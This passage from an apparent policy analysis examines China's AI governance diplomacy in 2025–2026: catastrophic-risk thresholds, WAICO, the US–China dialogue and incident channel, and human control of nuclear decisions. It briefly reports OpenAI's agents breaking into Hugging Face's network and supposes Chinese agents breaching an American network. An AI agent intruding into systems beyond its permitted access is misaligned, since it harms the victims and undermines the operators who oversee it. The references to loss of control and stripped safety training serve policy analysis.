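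Webster thinks there should be some level of risk at which Beijing would stop a release, but he doubts that a benchmark score alone would define it. Officials would also consider whether anybody hostile to China had the skill, money and motive to use the model, so they may tolerate a fairly dangerous model that mostly threatens other countries, at least until a disaster abroad damages China's reputation. He thinks a laboratory demonstration of AI helping to create a dangerous pathogen could also prompt officials to act, although they might filter training data without restricting open release.

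In mid-August Webster asked whether Beijing would really be comfortable with an open model as capable as Mythos. Within weeks, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April. The two testers used different setups, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the models are clearly in the same range. Beijing could have blocked the release of GLM-5.3's weights and did not, which partly answers Webster's question. If Beijing has an unstated limit on cyber capability, it is probably above the level that alarmed Anthropic.

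Chinese officials may also believe they have time. Several Chinese experts told Webster that American laboratories would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, so Beijing could see it and block the next Chinese release. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, similarly suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" that worry their American rivals. This strategy depends on a gap that AISI has already measured at as little as four months. It also requires Beijing to see a dangerous model before its developer releases it, and Z.ai itself chose the date of GLM-5.3's public release in August.

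## What Beijing proposed to other governments in 2025 and 2026

Between July 2025 and July 2026, Beijing and bodies close to it issued six main texts addressed to many countries at once, as the Chinese government sought agreement with other states on how to govern AI. Xi Jinping also discussed AI with President Trump at three meetings in 2026. No public account of the six texts mentions a level of capability at which a developer would have to stop. The clearest limit in China's AI diplomacy came earlier, in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

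| Text | Issuer | Closest it comes to a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | World AI Conference | Safety tests that countries would mutually recognize |
| Arms control white paper, November 2025 | China's State Council Information Office | Weapon systems under human control |
| Report on a global safety framework, November 2025 | Experts of the World Internet Conference | Halting deployment when a catastrophic risk appears |
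| Speech to the World AI Conference, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI "always under human control" |
| Initiative on AI agents, July 2026 | CAC and other bodies | Safeguards for design, deployment and operation |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 29 founding states | AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |

### Shared tests without a pass mark

The Global AI Governance Action Plan was released at the same Shanghai conference as Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines. The full text, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the idea that AI is an "international public good". The testing provisions in its 13 proposals come closest to a threshold. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), the plan recommends shared platforms for safety tests whose results different countries would accept, along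 with risk assessments, emergency response and a global framework for sharing threat information.

Under mutual recognition, a British regulator could accept a test run in Shanghai without repeating it, and a Chinese regulator could accept one run in London. The two countries would need to use the same test under the same conditions and have some reason to trust each other's testers, but they could set different limits. For example, both could accept that a model had scored 54% on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws, while only one forbade its developer to publish the weights. Mutual recognition would therefore make an international threshold easier to check, but somebody would still have to propose one.

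The plan also includes an "open source compliance system" and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Most people in these communities already have the weights, so the guidelines do little to settle whether a developer should publish a dangerous model.

Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect because it appeared under the conference's name and no government body publicly took charge of it. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organizations also met at the conference, but their meeting produced no immediate result.

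On July 17, 2026, at the next World AI Conference, the CAC itself presented an initiative on AI agents with other organizations. Its main aim is for agents from different companies and countries to work together. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026), from a civil society project on digital policy, describes the initiative as non-binding and lists common ways of identifying agents, technical interfaces, communication rules and shared infrastructure. The safety part covers cybersecurity, ethics and cross-border data transfers, and MLex's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for trusted, interoperable AI agents* (2026) also lists safety governance throughout an agent's life.

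Identifying agents could help with safety. When an agent breaks into a foreign company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the victim needs to find out quickly who runs it and who can stop it. But agents that connect easily across borders can also cause trouble abroad. The published summaries of the initiative do not mention any behavior that would require an operator to shut an agent down.

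One week after the Shanghai conference, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for the Asia-Pacific economic grouping APEC, whose members include the United States. The forum's statement, published in Chinese by APEC (2026), encourages "safety-first" AI development and encourages members to support open-source models with strong safeguards during development and deployment. The statement is one of the few texts on open models that both Beijing and Washington could accept, probably because it does not define "strong".

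### Chemical weapons, and the gap around them

The State Council Information Office released the central government's white paper on arms control on November 27, 2025. It describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this is the first policy document in which the central government explicitly highlighted that danger.

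The white paper does not connect AI with nuclear, biological or cyber threats, but Chinese government bodies have raised AI risks in biology and nuclear weapons elsewhere. Concordia AI suggests that the white paper focuses on chemistry because its drafters wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

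The choice of the OPCW as a partner matters because it enforces a treaty, keeps lists of controlled chemicals and inspects chemical plants. A government that wanted an international limit on AI help with chemical weapons could take the proposal there, although the inspectors would have to learn how to examine models. Biological weapons have no equivalent body, and Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, pointed out in a Chinese journal that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a legally binding way of verifying compliance. She also warned that people can strip the safety training from a model and use it to reconstruct dangerous biological material. Concordia AI sees possible common ground on verifying the biological treaty because Trump and a senior State Department official have spoken in favor of using AI for it.

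On military AI, the white paper recommends keeping weapon systems under human control, checking their quality and preparing for failures, and it repeats China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race. These recommendations are broad enough that a drone that picks its own target after a soldier launches it could count as being under human control or not, depending on who interprets the phrase.

### Who would press the stop button

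The text with the strongest consequence was an expert report published in November 2025 by the World Internet Conference, an annual event that the CAC organizes. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included people from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and foreign academics such as Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton.

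In their view, too few countries take part in the joint testing of advanced models, and the United Nations should be at the center of a wider system. Under that system, as Concordia AI summarizes it, governments would agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and would jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive areas of CBRN weapons and missiles. They would use shared testing tools to warn one another. If they identified a catastrophic risk, they could activate emergency protocols that include suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment.

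That last step is structured like a threshold, but its condition is weak because governments may disagree over whether a risk is catastrophic. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model completed a simulated attack on a power grid, and British and Chinese testers got the same result. Britain might call for a halt, while China might reply that a real grid has defenders and the simulation did not. Agreeing in advance on a score that would trigger a halt would prevent most of that argument. For open models, the power to suspend experiments would be far more useful than the power to halt deployment.

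The evidence in the report's opening chapter also relates more to everyday harms than to catastrophes. It shows recorded AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but over 60% of them concerned reliability and digital security, rights and privacy, or transparency. The report also criticizes export controls, arguing that they make countries less willing to cooperate on safety.

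Concordia AI thinks the report could influence the CAC because the regulator has close ties to the conference. It also found little sign of interest from politicians. The official accounts of that year's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety.

Eight months later, Xi gave the subject far more prominence in his speech of July 17, 2026, published in full as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). The speech contains two passages on catastrophic risk. In one, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that would prevent malicious use and always keep AI under human control. In the other, near the end, he asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

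The experts' report and Xi's speech both include early warning and emergency response, but only the report includes suspending experiments and halting deployment. Heads of state rarely discuss test procedures in keynote speeches, so the omission isn't strong evidence that Beijing opposes those steps. Still, foreign diplomats can't quote the speech to show that Xi supports a halt.

Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute suggests in the DigiChina forum that this distinction could show concern about flaws in model design. TC260's English text translates the Chinese word for "secondary" as "derivative", so Xi was probably borrowing terms from China's own framework. In the same passage he told other governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was evidently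 referring to American technology restrictions. Any limit that Washington justified on national security grounds would meet this objection.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

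SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 WAICO members, including Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia, Vietnam and Iran. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may join, and the Council may admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's three priorities are to help developing countries build their own AI skills, to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and to support the United Nations. SESEC mentions reducing risks among the general aims, but safety is not one of the priorities.

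The membership had reached 38 by August 19 (ChinaTechNews, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it, and on November 10 the organization was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

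WAICO could set a threshold, because its Council can create a working group on catastrophic risks without amending the treaty. But SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. If the group agreed on a cyberattack threshold, China and perhaps Russia would have to do most of the testing, mainly on Chinese models, so outsiders would have little reason to rely on the results.

The organization still has considerable reach. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members on its list cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

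### What Beijing and Washington wrote down

China's talks with the United States have produced less written text but one actual limit. Officials often describe more than the two governments have put in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Only said aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and Biden, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No further limit reported |
| Xi and Trump, Beijing, May 2026 | The two governments will start an AI dialogue | The talks will aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
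| Xi and Trump, Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | No further limit reported |
| Xi and Trump, Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" (China's account) | "Joint guardrails"; humans always take part in military decisions made with AI |

The nuclear statement comes close to a red line in the strict sense, because it rules out one identifiable step. But it leaves much unsettled, including how far a leader may rely on AI. If an AI system tells a president that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a launch, and the president approves it, a human has made the decision but based it almost entirely on the machine's output. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that banning AI from nuclear command and communications altogether is unrealistic, so the two countries need more detailed red lines that both can accept.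 He would also like Britain, France and Russia to join the agreement. The two governments cannot inspect each other's command systems, and the promise required little of them, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide.

The 2024 statement followed a round of government talks on AI that May. China and the United States then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no agenda. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would be about stopping powerful models from reaching non-state actors and might start within four to eight weeks. Beijing confirmed neither the topic nor the timing.

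Bessent's agenda would be uncomfortable for China because the easiest way for a non-state actor to get a powerful model is to download one, and the strongest downloadable models are Chinese. Shortly before the meeting, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had described the aim more loosely, as a "race to the top" on safety in which both sides check their brakes before setting off. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was willing to discuss cyberattacks, loss of control and incident reporting, but warned against using AI security to justify treating open-source models as a security threat. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow topics, such as comparing evaluation methods and holding joint accident drills.

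Xi's visit to Washington in September produced plans for an AI dialogue and a line of communication about AI incidents, according to *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026). It brought no relief from American export controls. The two governments had already agreed on a dialogue in May, so the talks had evidently moved more slowly than Bessent expected. The incident channel was new. It would be useful after something has gone wrong, whereas a threshold is supposed to apply earlier, but by reporting incidents to each other the two governments would gradually learn which AI abilities caused them.

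Trump said the two countries had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

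Bessent's version appears much broader than the nuclear statement because it covers all military decisions. It is also looser, since an officer who glances at a list of targets and approves it is "involved" but has little control over the decision. The 2025 white paper had already recommended human control of weapon systems, so China could probably accept the idea. Until the two governments write it down, either can deny having agreed to it.

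### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development worldwide. The foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, The News International reported.

Chinese officials had good reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal to slow everybody down, because he openly wanted China to remain behind. He said that one goal was to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", and he continued to support controls on advanced chip exports to China. Some analysts regard those controls as pacing that the United States already imposes on China alone.

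Beijing also had economic reasons. China's new five-year plan depends heavily on using AI across the economy, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. An agreed slowdown would conflict with that policy even if an impartial body had designed it.

Amodei also did not speak for Washington. The same week, Trump called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax". If Beijing had accepted the proposal, it would have had no American government to sign it with, so its refusal is weaker evidence of how China would answer a formal offer.

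Some Chinese experts accept a pause if China controls it. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI systems. He calls this a legal "safety valve" and wants strict criteria to prevent abuse. Cai made a similar point about diplomacy, writing that China would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume, but the two sides have no text that they wrote together.

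### What would draw other states in, and what would keep them out

China offers other countries more practical help than rules. In his speech Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years. He also promised AI application centers with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Divided among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, the training would come to only seven or eight places per country each year. China's open-weight models are probably the greater attraction, since a ministry can download them without a subscription and adapt them to its own language. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) outlines an action plan from China's economic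 planners that also offers better access to data and computing power.

Beijing also promises not to interfere. In a position paper for the UN dated July 23, 2026, it wrote that countries should "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and may choose their own path in digital technology. The CAC's initiative on agents has a section on respecting different governance models. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks such offers carry more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which are most of the world, than in Washington.

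Both attractions make a common threshold harder to agree on. A limit on catastrophic risk works only if every country with capable developers applies it, while digital sovereignty implies that each country may decline. And a rule against publishing the most capable Chinese models would deny WAICO's members part of what they joined for. A government in Kenya or Laos could reasonably ask why it should lose access to a model because an American or British laboratory found it too good at hacking. Chinese diplomats would need an answer before proposing such a rule to their own organization.

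Washington has given these governments a different reason to hesitate. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition that aims to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI models. In January Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, said he was not interested in a "purity test" for members that also worked with China, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) reported that by August the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners they would have to choose. A US official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways", and the letter reads, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that the letter never names China and was intended for 35 recipients, all of which had signed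 an American statement on AI in June.

Outlook Business' *China or US* reported that the State Department declined to comment on the draft and that Reuters could not establish when officials would send it. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, has the most immediate problem. It has critical minerals that Washington wants, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch.

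China and the United States are both pressing Southeast Asian countries over their AI blocs. Seven of the region's countries are on SESEC's list of WAICO members, but Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not. Dylan Loh of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University said that the pressure was not new, but that the major powers were now "much more prepared" to apply it in public (NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026)). Singapore's absence matters especially for safety testing, because its experts have worked with a Chinese institute on red-teaming and also belong to the Western network of safety institutes. If American pressure keeps such countries out, WAICO will lack the members best able to check a risk limit proposed by China.

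Other countries have their own doubts. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese standards in practice. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China finds the offer more attractive than most of Beijing's earlier attempts at international technology bodies, which were not particularly successful, but she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries joins.

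### Whether Beijing means it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, made the case for optimism in a July 2026 memo with 12 entries showing that Chinese officials and scientists want to coordinate on AI. One is from 2023, when China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and asked for humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious but ignored danger.

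MIRI has an interest in finding such signals, because a halt would be pointless without China. Five of the 12 entries concern scientists, scholars or the founding of CnAISDA, none of which can commit the state. Of the seven that quote officials or official texts, only the nuclear agreement contains a limit. The other six show that Beijing has consistently talked about the risk, but a government that intended to do nothing could have made nearly all the same statements.

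Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic. He wrote before the May summit that China had little willingness to make or keep "robust international commitments" on AI safety, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The Chinese companies that missed the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks lend his view some support, since Beijing did not visibly press them to publish. There is a lot of evidence that China is reluctant to make robust commitments but much less that it would fail to keep them, because Beijing has made almost no commitments on AI precise enough to break.

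He still sees some hope for cooperation and expects the long-term risks to require it, since a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could do catastrophic damage to both countries. Michael Zeng of City University of Hong Kong agrees that both governments fear where the race is heading. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group leaves open whether Beijing's new emphasis on safety is strategic or opportunistic.

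The speeches have come from increasingly senior officials, which favors MIRI's reading. In 2023 an ambassador asked for warning and response mechanisms, in 2025 the premier asked for a global framework with broad consensus, and in 2026 Xi asked for both. But the content has hardly become more precise, and McGuire could fairly point out that Zhang's stop button was more concrete than anything in Xi's speech.

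The incident channel may test Beijing's sincerity better than another speech would. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American network, Beijing would have to decide whether to tell Washington before the victim discovered the breach. Reporting it would embarrass a national champion and might lead to new sanctions, so a government that cared only about appearances would be tempted to stay silent. The Trump administration would face the same temptation if the agents were American.
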